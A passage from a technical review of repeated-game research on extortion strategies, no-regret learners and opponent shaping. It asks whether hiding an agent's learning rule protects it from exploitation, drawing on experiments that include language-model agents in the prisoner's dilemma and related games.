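| 50% of the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% of the time | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A learner that follows its own score therefore climbs towards full cooperation, and each point it gains brings X three.

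Even a learner that starts out always defecting gains on average by cooperating once after a mutual defection. It loses 1 point in that round, but X cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and continues with probability 1/2 after each round in which X cooperates and the learner defects. The learner can therefore expect 7/13 rounds of cooperation from X, each worth 4 extra points. Its expected net gain is 28/13 − 1, or about 1.15 points.

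Press and Dyson's simulations always ended at the extortioner's maximum score, but they had not proved that a learner would always get there. Chen and Zinger gave a proof in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2014). They considered every smooth path through the learner's memory-one strategies along which its score keeps rising and which ends only when no small change would improve it. If 2P < S + T < 2R, as when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, all such paths end with the learner cooperating fully or behaving as if it did. This is because raising any of the learner's four probabilities of cooperating never lowers its score, so the learner cannot get stuck at a lower peak. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) later covered players that discount future payoffs, which Chen and Zinger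 had not considered.

The extortioner gets this result "without knowing how the other player will evolve," as Chen and Zinger put it. The extortioner doesn't use the learner's parameters or the form of its update, and the learning rate affects only how long the extortioner waits. Changing strategy quickly doesn't help the learner either, because the accounting argument holds even when the learner's strategy changes. Concealing the learning rule therefore gives almost no protection from extortion by commitment. Concealing payoffs could give more, since the extortioner needs both players' payoffs to compute its four probabilities.

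The proof depends on the game's payoffs. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, tested a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S were 5, 4, 3 and 0, so that S + T is less than 2P. They tried 100 zero-determinant strategies against learners that started from random strategies and changed them in small steps to raise their own payoff. Against every zero-determinant strategy, some learners ended up in mutual defection, about 15 percent on average. The small step away from always-defect, which gains 1.15 in the example above, loses points in this game.

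Fixed strategies outside the zero-determinant family can also fail with the standard payoffs. Against one such strategy, 61 percent of Mirani and McAvoy's learners settled on defection and earned 1.06, although they could have earned 2.57 by cooperating. The fixed player earned 0.99 instead of 3.29. An exploiter would benefit in such cases from knowing where a learner starts and how it searches. Secrecy therefore makes the exploiter's profit less certain, but the learner gains nothing from getting stuck at a poor strategy.

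An exploiter that knows only that its co-player pursues reward can do more than extort. Some zero-determinant strategies fix the co-player's score at any chosen level between P and R, whatever the co-player does. With the standard payoffs, cooperating with probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds that score at 2. Press and Dyson pointed out that the exploiter could move slowly between such strategies, setting a higher score when the co-player has behaved as the exploiter wants and a lower one when it has not. The exploiter would then be training the co-player without needing to know how it learns.

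### Refusing to adapt

The surest defence against an extortioner is to stop adapting to it. If Y always defects against the factor-3 strategy, both players earn 1 point per round. Y's score is 0.91 lower than if it gave in, and X's is 2.73 lower. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner may lower its demand in response, but if the extortioner will never change its strategy, refusing just reduces Y's score.

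Y does not have to defect all the time to resist. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands, and called them unbending. One group consists of generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Suppose Y always falls short of 3 by twice as much as X does. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, Chen and Fu's formula gives:

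| X's extortion factor | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to raise its own score will lower the factor towards 1, where both players earn 3. This reverses the roles, because the extortioner now learns while its co-player, Y, stays fixed. In the meantime, Y earns less than it would by giving in. At a factor of 3, it earns 1.40 instead of 1.91.

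In experiments with people, extortion has done both worse and better than generosity. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every participant they met, but participants refused to cooperate fully with them, so extortion earned less than generosity. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played long games and knew that the co-player was a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives. A plausible explanation is that people see little point in punishing a program that cannot change its strategy. Human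 extortioners may also hold out if they have other incentives. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, those who received a bonus for outscoring their co-player did not give way.

Secrecy does not help an agent that defends itself by refusing an extortioner's demands, because the extortioner lowers its demands only once it notices that demanding more earns it less. The agent does better if the extortioner can see early that it intends to refuse.

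### Learners that minimize regret

The extortion results concern learners that try to raise their long-run score and so account for how the co-player reacts to them. Many practical algorithms instead aim for low regret. A learner's regret is the total it would have scored by playing the single best action in every round, against the moves the co-player actually made, minus its actual total. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the co-player does. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much a strategic player, the optimizer, can score against such a learner in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

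They compared it with the Stackelberg value, V. V is the most the optimizer could earn in a single round if it publicly committed to an action, or to a random mix of actions, and the learner then chose its best reply. Their results cover games of T rounds. The term o(T) is an amount that becomes negligible per round as T grows.

- Against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure at least (V − ε)T − o(T), for any ε above zero, however small. The proof assumes that the learner has no redundant action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.
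- If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the optimizer can get no more than VT + o(T).
- If the learner has only two actions, the limit is again VT + o(T).
- If the learner has three or more actions and belongs to a common family of algorithms called mean-based, there are games where the optimizer can get V′T − o(T), with V′ larger than V.

To secure V, the optimizer plays nearly the same mix of actions in every round, shifted slightly from the ideal mix so that the reply it wants is the learner's best by a clear margin. Each time the learner plays something else, its regret grows by at least that margin, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a negligible share of rounds. The optimizer needs to know the payoffs and that the learner has a no-regret guarantee, but nothing else about the learner's algorithm. It again exploits the learner by committing, this time to a mix of single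 moves instead of a strategy that responds to the last round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, so every act of cooperation adds to a learner's regret. A no-regret learner therefore almost never cooperates in the long run, even if its co-player would have rewarded it. The factor-3 extortioner and a tit-for-tat player would each get only 1 per round against it. Such a learner is safe from extortion even if its rule is public, but only because the regret standard leaves out how its behaviour affects the co-player, and it gives up mutual cooperation for the same reason.

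### A game where knowing the rule pays

A mean-based learner tracks the total each action would have earned so far and almost always plays one whose total is at or near the highest. Multiplicative Weights, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions with good records, is mean-based, as are several other popular no-regret methods. Deng and colleagues constructed a game to show how an optimizer can exploit this behavior. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviewed later research and traced the same game step by step. In each cell below, the optimizer's payoff comes first.

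| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which gives it 2. But if it commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to Up between half and about 91 percent of the time, the learner plays Right, but Up and Right gives the optimizer −2, so it averages at most 0. If it plays Up more often than that, the learner plays Left and the optimizer gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

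Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer can do much better by changing its play halfway. Over 1,000 rounds, if the learner simply plays whichever action has the highest total, the game goes as follows:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
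| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. For the last 450 rounds Mid is the learner's best reply, and playing it would have earned the learner 450 points. The learner avoids Mid because of its bad record from the first half. Yet its regret is zero, since it ends with a total of 0 and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. (A real mean-based algorithm changes actions more gradually, which costs the optimizer a little.)

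Deng and colleagues stress that the same plan works against any mean-based learner, so hiding which mean-based algorithm an agent uses, or its exact learning rate, would not stop the plan in a long game. Hiding the learner's internal state would not help either, because its running totals depend only on its payoffs and the optimizer's past moves. An optimizer that knows the payoffs can compute the totals itself. Deng and colleagues turned this into a general planning method, in which the optimizer steers the totals from one region to another and collects its own payoff from the action the learner favours in each. When they published it, nobody had a general way to find the best route.

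Keeping its payoffs secret may not protect a mean-based learner either. Hartline describes a result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller faces a mean-based buyer whose valuation is private. The seller knows only the probabilities of different valuations, but can still design a sequence of auctions that takes the whole gain from trade. If the buyer instead gave its best reply in each round, the seller would earn only the ordinary monopoly revenue, which is less.

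### How much the exploiter loses

If the rule is secret, the optimizer can still commit and secure about V. Secrecy therefore reduces its earnings by at most the difference between V and what it could earn by tracking a known rule. That difference is 0.9 per round in the game above, but zero in zero-sum games and when a no-regret learner has only two actions.

Secrecy can still make tracking risky. Suppose the learner in the same game plays whichever action did best over the last 50 rounds. (This is not a no-regret learner, because Hartline shows that any rule without randomness can have large regret against some sequence of payoffs.) When the optimizer switches to Down, this learner drops Left after 5 rounds, plays Right for 20, and then plays Mid for the rest of the game. If the optimizer keeps to its plan, it ends with about −910 points instead of the 900 it would have won against the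 mean-based learner.

But the optimizer can see which action the learner takes. If the optimizer returned to Up as soon as the learner played Mid, it would lose only about 50 points over the whole game. An optimizer that didn't know which of these two learners it faced, and cared only about its average score, would try the plan if it put the chance of facing the mean-based one above about 6 percent. Hiding the rule would therefore protect the learner only if mean-based algorithms were rare, or if the optimizer would lose many more points by finding out than it does here.

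A designer can also remove the optimizer's advantage without secrecy. Deng and colleagues proved that a learner with a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, limits the optimizer to about V in every game of this kind, even if the learner's rule is public. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, found that any algorithm without this guarantee can be exploited in some game.

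These results concern one optimizer and one learner. With several learners, the optimizer may not be able to secure even V, as *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows with a three-player example. Two learners each earn 1 when they coordinate on either of two outcomes, and the optimizer earns 1 from one of these and 0 from the other. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners settle on the outcome it prefers. But two no-regret learners that start at the other outcome stay there, and the optimizer gets 0. It can secure only a weaker value, which allows for the worst way the learners might coordinate, and D'Andrea's proof of this requires the learners to meet a stricter standard than ordinary no regret. An exploiter facing several learners therefore has more reason to find out how each one learns, because commitment alone no longer determines what they will do.

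## Can a shaper work without being shown the rule?

Even when an agent's learning rule is hidden, a co-player can watch how its behaviour changes from one game to the next. An exploiter that tracks a learner needs to predict those changes, and researchers have built shapers that do so with less and less information. An early one estimates the co-player's policy but assumes its learning rule, while later ones use only the record of play.

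### Estimating the policy, assuming the rule

In the version of LOLA that Foerster and colleagues built for hidden parameters, the agent estimates its co-player's θ₂. It takes the situations the co-player faced and the actions it chose, and looks for the parameters that make those actions most likely:

θ̂₂ = the value of θ₂ that maximizes Σ log π(uₜ | sₜ; θ₂)

Here π(uₜ | sₜ; θ₂) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ₂ takes action uₜ in situation sₜ. Because the co-player keeps learning, the agent keeps refitting θ̂₂ to the most recent play. It then uses θ̂₂ instead of θ₂ in the ordinary LOLA update.

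In the Coin Game, estimation lowered the share of coins that LOLA agents took in their own colour from about 80 to about 60 percent. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. When a share p of the coins taken are own-colour, the pair's joint score therefore rises by an average of 2p − 1 per coin. Agents that ignore colour have a p of one half and average 0, compared with 0.6 at 80 percent and 0.2 at 60 percent. If the agents collected coins at the same rate in both cases, estimation removed about two thirds of the pair's gain from cooperating.

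Estimation does this much harm because both derivatives in the shaping term depend on θ₂, so an error in the estimate makes the update both noisier and biased. More data would not entirely solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues later showed that LOLA's update depends on how a policy represents behaviour internally, so an estimate that matches the co-player's behaviour perfectly can still produce the wrong update.

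This experiment hid the agents' parameters but not the learning rule. Each LOLA agent still assumed the other was a naive learner and used the other's rewards to predict its next step. The drop from 80 to 60 percent therefore doesn't measure the effect of hiding the learning rule.

### Treating the learner as an environment

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the assumed rule altogether. Their method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's learning as an environment to master by trial and error. In the IPD, training works as follows:

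1. A co-player starts with a random policy.
2. M-FOS chooses a policy, and the two policies play one episode.
3. The co-player updates by its own rule, which M-FOS has no access to.
4. M-FOS looks at the two policies and chooses its next one. This continues for 100 episodes.
5. A general-purpose optimization method adjusts how M-FOS chooses policies, so as to raise its total reward over all 100 episodes. Then a new random co-player arrives.

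The average rewards per round, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2, were:

| Shaper | Co-player | Shaper's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA had a perfect model of the naive learner's update but still earned much less than M-FOS, which had no model of it. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one step ahead. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, and the learner's policy swung back and forth in response.

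The naive learner would have earned at least −2 by always defecting, but it earned −2.14, which shows that M-FOS exploited its slow updates. Lu and colleagues checked this with a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy in advance and take a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. This learner left no delay to exploit, so M-FOS went back to extortion by commitment. It used a policy close to the fixed extortion strategies of Press and Dyson and earned −0.71.

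M-FOS does not always find a weakness to exploit. Lu and colleagues trained it both with an evolutionary algorithm and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and the table gives the better result for each pairing. The evolutionary version exploited LOLA, but the PPO version earned −1.03 while LOLA earned −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

M-FOS can also be too slow. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point to the other. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA tended to commit to going straight after a single update. M-FOS had to start from a random policy and scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

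In these small games, M-FOS received both players' exact policy parameters after every episode, but not the opponent's learning rule. It had to rely on the record of play alone only in the Coin Game, where it scored 44.26 playing against a naive learner trained with PPO, which scored −24.62. Two such learners playing each other scored 4.25 each.

### Memory within and across episodes

A shaper that sees only the play, and not its co-player's learning rule, needs to remember what happened. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of memory. History is what has happened in the current episode, which an agent needs in order to reward or punish recent moves. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which shows how the co-player's policy has been changing. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two. Their method, SHAPER,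 uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new co-player arrives. COALA-PG and the learned rule of Lee and colleagues also work from the record of play.

In an IPD with 100-round episodes, SHAPER earned −0.1 per round and its naive co-player earned −2.8. No fixed strategy could do so well against a learner that eventually finds its best reply. Such a learner gets at least −2, because it can defect every round, and the payoffs then limit the other player to −0.5. SHAPER gained the remaining 0.4 per round by tracking the learner, so concealment might take away that gain.

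Khan and colleagues also tested SHAPER against a co-player that stopped learning without warning after two episodes, a change that had never occurred in SHAPER's training. The best response is then to stop shaping the co-player and exploit its frozen policy.

| Shaper | Shaper's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| SHAPER without context | −1.25 | −1.75 |

SHAPER defected against co-players that had frozen as defectors and exploited those that had frozen as cooperators. It could detect from play alone that the co-player was no longer learning. Still, freezing protected the co-player somewhat, since it earned only −2.8 when it kept learning.

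The length of each episode also matters. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. When Khan and colleagues wiped SHAPER's memory between episodes, it won nothing in two-round episodes, but in 100-round episodes it won 0.5 points per round, as much as with its full memory. A hundred rounds were enough for it to work out its co-player's behavior again in each episode.

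The same researchers found problems with the Coin Game that weaken the earlier evidence from it. The board often shows what an agent has just done. For example, two agents and a coin on one square nearly always mean that one of them moved to take the other's coin. A shaper with no memory did about as well as SHAPER. Trained agents could also collect the coins so quickly that a new co-player had little chance to learn. M-FOS's high score in this game is therefore weak evidence that it had inferred how its co-player learns.

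Khan and colleagues preferred a larger grid game in which agents collect cooperate and defect tokens and then meet for a round of the prisoner's dilemma. The mix of tokens an agent holds sets its probability of cooperating, and agents see only part of the grid. Two naive learners playing each other earned 5.56 each per episode. When SHAPER played a naive learner, SHAPER earned 22.44 and the learner earned 21.49. SHAPER collected most of the defect tokens early on, which left its co-player to learn with cooperate tokens. If the learner had somehow blocked this influence by hiding its rule, it would have lost most of its reward.

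### How much interaction it takes

Shapers that learn by trial and error need a lot of practice. For the IPD, Khan and colleagues ran 5,000 generations of evolutionary selection with 1,000 candidate agents in each, and every candidate played 100 episodes of 100 rounds. That is 50 billion rounds, not counting the parallel games each candidate played. Training in the larger grid game took about five days on eight graphics processors.

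Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied how this need grows with the size of the game. They simplified M-FOS into a version called R-FOS, which stores its estimates in a table and tries every option a set number of times before relying on it. They proved a limit on how many steps R-FOS can take before it shapes a naive learner almost as well as possible, apart from a fixed rounding error. When R-FOS works from the record of play, the limit grows in proportion to

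(|S| · |A|)^(2nh)

where |S| is the number of situations in the game, |A| the number of actions, n the number of agents and h the number of past rounds that R-FOS takes into account. A single round of matching pennies has one situation and two actions, so with two agents the expression becomes 16^h. Each additional round of memory multiplies the limit by 16. In the IPD, with five situations and two actions, it would multiply it by 10,000.

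Fung and colleagues' experiments in matching pennies only partly match the formula. R-FOS needed about 4,000 episodes when it took two past rounds into account and about 65,000 with three, which is the predicted 16-fold increase, but it still needed only about 65,000 with four. The formula is also an upper limit for one very thorough algorithm, so it doesn't prove that every shaper needs this much data. Neural networks, unlike tables, can generalize from situations they have seen to similar ones. The result does show why a method that explores every possibility soon becomes impractical, and Fung and colleagues could not run R-FOS on any of the more complex games in which Lu and colleagues had tested M-FOS.

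### When the payoffs are secret too

The shapers described so far do not need to work out what the co-player wants, either because the games are symmetric or because the shapers can find a profitable policy by trial and error. An exploiter that relies on commitment has to know which reply the learner prefers. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, asked whether it can learn this during play. The optimizer aims for the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a mix of actions, as in the work of Deng and colleagues, but here it knows only its own payoffs.

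If the optimizer knows only that the learner has low regret, no method works in every case. Zhang and colleagues constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps it below the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. Because a no-regret guarantee allows a small amount of regret, the learner can make some misleading moves, which can keep the optimizer from learning its payoffs accurately.

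Knowing part of the learning rule can restore the optimizer's advantage. Suppose both players have two actions, and the optimizer knows that each update moves the learner towards its better reply. The optimizer can play a mix of its actions and see from the learner's shift which reply is better against that mix. Each further test can halve the range containing the mix at which the learner's preference changes. Ten such tests locate that point to within a thousandth of the original range. The optimizer then commits to a mix slightly to the safe side of it. Zhang and colleagues proved that this approach works against two-action learners that always improve their payoff, and that the exploration takes a negligible share of the game. It also works against a common family of gradient methods if the optimizer knows their step sizes and the function that determines the form of each step.

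Hiding the learning rule can therefore help hide payoffs. An agent that hides its reserve price in a negotiation but publishes its learning rule may reveal the price through its updates. However, the impossibility result pairs each optimizer with a learner suited to frustrating it, so a designer who picks an ordinary no-regret algorithm and keeps it secret is not guaranteed the same protection. On the other hand, the optimizer in this model sees the learner's exact probabilities in every round, while a real one would usually see only single moves and need longer.

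### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the approach to large language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each chose its move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive learner updated with PPO after each 20-round episode. The shaper updated only once every five episodes, so each of its updates drew on play that spanned several of the learner's updates.

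The shaper's prompt contained the payoffs, the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred. It contained nothing about the learner's parameters or learning rule. After training, the average rewards per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
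| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper took almost all of the payoff. A fixed strategy could get at most about 3.67 from a learner that found the best reply to it. In the stag hunt, both players earn most by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Naive learners usually settled on hare, but the shaper led its co-player to stag. In the last row, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and it then led its co-player to cooperate. The co-player earned nearly three times as much as it would have with another naive learner.

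Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes, which reset after every episode. The pair still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information within an episode was not enough. But this learner differed from the shaper in both how long it remembered and how often it updated, so we can't tell from this control which of the two the shaper needed.

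These results are weaker evidence of how a shaper would do against an unfamiliar learner, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper against the learner it had trained with. Shapers also succeeded against learners that started out with different tendencies to cooperate, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each one and adjusted some training settings to the opponent. The experiments show that a language model can learn to exploit a particular learner without being told the learner's rule, given enough time with it.

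### Where concealment still helps

Almost every successful shaper in these experiments had practised on the rule that it later exploited. M-FOS and SHAPER trained against a series of fresh copies of the same kind of learner, so they didn't need a description of its rule. M-FOS only needs to be able to run the co-player as a black box, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. If a company keeps its agent's learning rule secret but sells the agent to anyone, buyers can practise on it in private. A standard algorithm such as PPO is also easy to practise on, because a shaper can train against its own copies of the algorithm and then try the result on the real agent.

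Concealment is more useful when the shaper has to learn from the live agent, because experiments then take time and reduce its reward. Suppose a shaper in the IPD could earn −0.5 per round by committing to a fixed strategy and −0.1 by tracking, but earns −2 while it is still working out how its co-player learns. Compared with commitment, each round of exploration loses 1.5 and each round of tracking gains 0.4. After 1,000 rounds of exploration, the shaper would need another 3,750 rounds of tracking to make up the loss. In a shorter encounter, it does better to commit. Experiments may also be dangerous, and the Foundation gives the example of autonomous driving.

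A shaper that relies on practice with other kinds of co-player may misjudge a new one. Khan and colleagues trained several shapers only against naive learners, then matched them with each other in the grid game with tokens. SHAPER earned 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08 when they met, far less than either had earned with naive learners. But SHAPER and a shaper without memory earned 28.61 and 20.23, so results with an unfamiliar co-player are not always bad. When they are, both sides can lose, so relying on a shaper's errors for protection is risky for an agent that is also trying to cooperate.

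In very short encounters, the learning rule hardly matters. The language-model learner changed its policy only after 20 rounds, so a co-player that left before then could exploit its current policy but could not steer its learning. Hiding the rule protects an agent most when the encounter is long enough for the agent to learn but too short for the co-player to work out how it learns. Even then, the protection depends on the rule being unusual, because if a designer deploys the same rule in thousands of agents, a shaper that meets each of them only once can combine what it learns from all of them.

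## Can agents cooperate when neither sees the other's rule?

M-FOS and SHAPER can steer a naive learner without being shown its learning rule. Cooperation is harder when both agents conceal their rules, because each has to find out from play alone that the other is worth cooperating with. Lee and colleagues and Weis and colleagues trained agents that never see a co-player's learning rule. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models that use each other's rewards only during training. All three methods produced cooperation in the IPD, but each gave the agents help in training that two unfamiliar agents with concealed rules would lack.

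### A learning rule that reads only its own experience

Lee and colleagues call their method DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). A DUOS agent plays a match of 20 rounds with one policy, updates the policy, and plays the next match. A small neural network computes the update. It considers five situations, namely the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and for each one it receives:

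- the share of the match that the agent spent in that situation
- how often the co-player cooperated there
- the agent's own probability of cooperating there
- the agent's average reward there

The network also receives the agent's average reward over the match and the agent's payoff table. Its memory lasts through the whole series of matches. It never receives the co-player's parameters, policy, learning rule or rewards.

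For each situation, the network receives the co-player's frequency of cooperation as (n₀ + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of rounds in that situation and n₀ is the number in which the co-player cooperated. If a situation never came up, the value is one half, and the agent still updates its policy there despite having no evidence about it. The network outputs a change of at most 1 in either direction to the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. An agent that cooperates half the time can therefore move to 73 percent after one match, 88 percent after two and 95 percent after three.

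Training adjusts this network so that an agent using it, starting from a random policy, earns as much as possible over 100 matches. Early matches count for more, which favours rules that learn quickly. The first stage used four kinds of co-player: another copy of the rule (weighted 40 percent), a naive learner (40 percent), an agent that almost always cooperated (10 percent) and one that almost always defected (10 percent).

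Lee and colleagues then added six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round they held the rule fixed, trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and then resumed training the rule with that opponent in the population. The exploiters could read the DUOS agent's current policy and chose their own after the agent had updated. The training mixture in this stage was 30 percent copies, 30 percent exploiters, 25 percent naive learners and 15 percent fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

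In matching pennies, this second stage clearly reduced the amount a newly trained exploiter could gain, from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. In the IPD, the exploiter's advantage over a tit-for-tat player fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, which could be chance. Both IPD figures are small, even though the exploiter had practised against the rule and could read the policy it produced. A DUOS agent would therefore gain little in the IPD by keeping its rule secret, at least against exploiters of this kind.

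### Copies cooperate, and a naive learner loses

When two DUOS agents with the same rule played 50 matches of the IPD, each starting from its own random policy, both cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds overall and in 99.8 percent by the end. Lee and colleagues also paired agents whose rules came from separate training runs, and these pairs learned to cooperate in much the same way. The cooperation therefore does not depend on the two rules being identical.

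The result also held in games the rule had not been trained on. Two copies of the IPD rule averaged 2.92 per round in Chicken, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and 3.79 out of 4 in the stag hunt.

With a naive learner, however, the same rule led to largely one-sided cooperation. Both players cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4 percent. Over all 50 matches, the DUOS agent averaged a payoff of 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90, which is less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting.

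To test whether the final policy alone explained the DUOS agent's advantage, Lee and colleagues took its policy from the last match and played it unchanged from the start against the same learner. The learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1 percent of rounds, and the fixed policy averaged 1.42. The advantage therefore came from changing policy as the learner changed, rather than from committing to a single extortionate strategy.

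The DUOS agent did this without seeing the learner's policy, while the learner saw the DUOS agent's exact policy after every match. The learner also took steps two and a half times as large as any used in the rule's training, so the rule did not depend on a learning rate from its training. Seeing the DUOS agent's policy did not protect the learner, because the learner could not anticipate how that policy would change.

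### How much of the cooperation was trained in

Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs whenever copies played each other during training. This removes the dilemma from those games:

| Outcome | Agent's own payoff | Payoff credited in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects, copy cooperates | 5 | 2.5 |
| Agent cooperates, copy defects | 0 | 2.5 |
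| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

With the credited payoffs, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its copy does. The training therefore rewarded cooperation between copies directly, and games between copies carried 40 percent of the weight in the first stage. Lee and colleagues did not report a version that credited each copy with only its own payoff, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Because the game is symmetric, the shared credit favours the rule that earns an agent the most when its co-player uses the same rule. A company that plans to deploy thousands of copies of an agent has good reason to train for that. Two rival companies that train separately and keep their rules secret do not share payoffs in this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether their agents would reach cooperation.

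Still, the network's inputs don't label the co-player as a copy. Training also rewarded the agent for exploiting naive learners and unconditional cooperators, so a rule that cooperated with everyone would have scored badly. The different outcomes against a copy and a naive learner had to come from what happened in the matches.

Another comparison suggests that seeing the co-player's policy adds little once agents have trained for self-play. Lee and colleagues trained a DUOS variant only against copies of itself and compared it with a version of M-FOS whose training moved gradually from naive learners to self-play. The two methods reached almost the same average score in the IPD, close to full cooperation. M-FOS, which sees both players' policies, cooperated nearly from the first match, while DUOS pairs took nine or ten matches. But M-FOS also sets its policy directly instead of adjusting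 it step by step from a random start, and it had trained on about eleven times as many self-play series. Its faster start may therefore have nothing to do with seeing the co-player's policy.

### Co-players with unfamiliar rules

Copies have, in effect, practised against each other's rule throughout training. Lee and colleagues' IPD tournament gives some idea of what happens without this familiarity. Scores are per-round averages over 50 matches, and mutual cooperation gives 3.

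| Co-player | DUOS earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA, estimating the policy | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Reciprocator | 2.53 | 1.82 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| COALA-PG, reconstructed | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| POLA, estimating the policy | 1.28 | 1.48 |

(Reciprocator is a method that adds rewards tied to the co-player's returns.)

DUOS agents did not fully cooperate with any other shaping method, and in several pairings both sides earned less than 2. Access to the DUOS agent's policy does not explain these results, since M-FOS had access to it after each match and SHAPER did not, yet the scores were similar. LOLA came closest to mutual cooperation, although it wrongly assumed that the DUOS agent was a naive learner.

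The co-players' earlier training probably matters more. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, so they had learned to exploit and had little experience of a partner that resists exploitation. The tournament therefore mixes the effect of an unfamiliar rule with the effect of meeting an exploiter. The rebuilt SHAPER also fell slightly short of its target in the IPD, and the rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no published code, did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had found in mixed pools.

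### Agents that have to work out whom they face

In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents cooperated even though each maximized only its own payoff. They played 100-round games against a mix of other learners and fixed memory-one strategies with random probabilities, and were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

The researchers used two training methods. With A2C, a standard algorithm, the agent tries actions and reinforces those that do better than expected. With Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), the agent learns to predict the course of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and shifts towards actions with better simulated results. Neither method includes a model of how the co-player learns. On average over ten runs, agents trained in the mixed pool cooperated whichever method was used.

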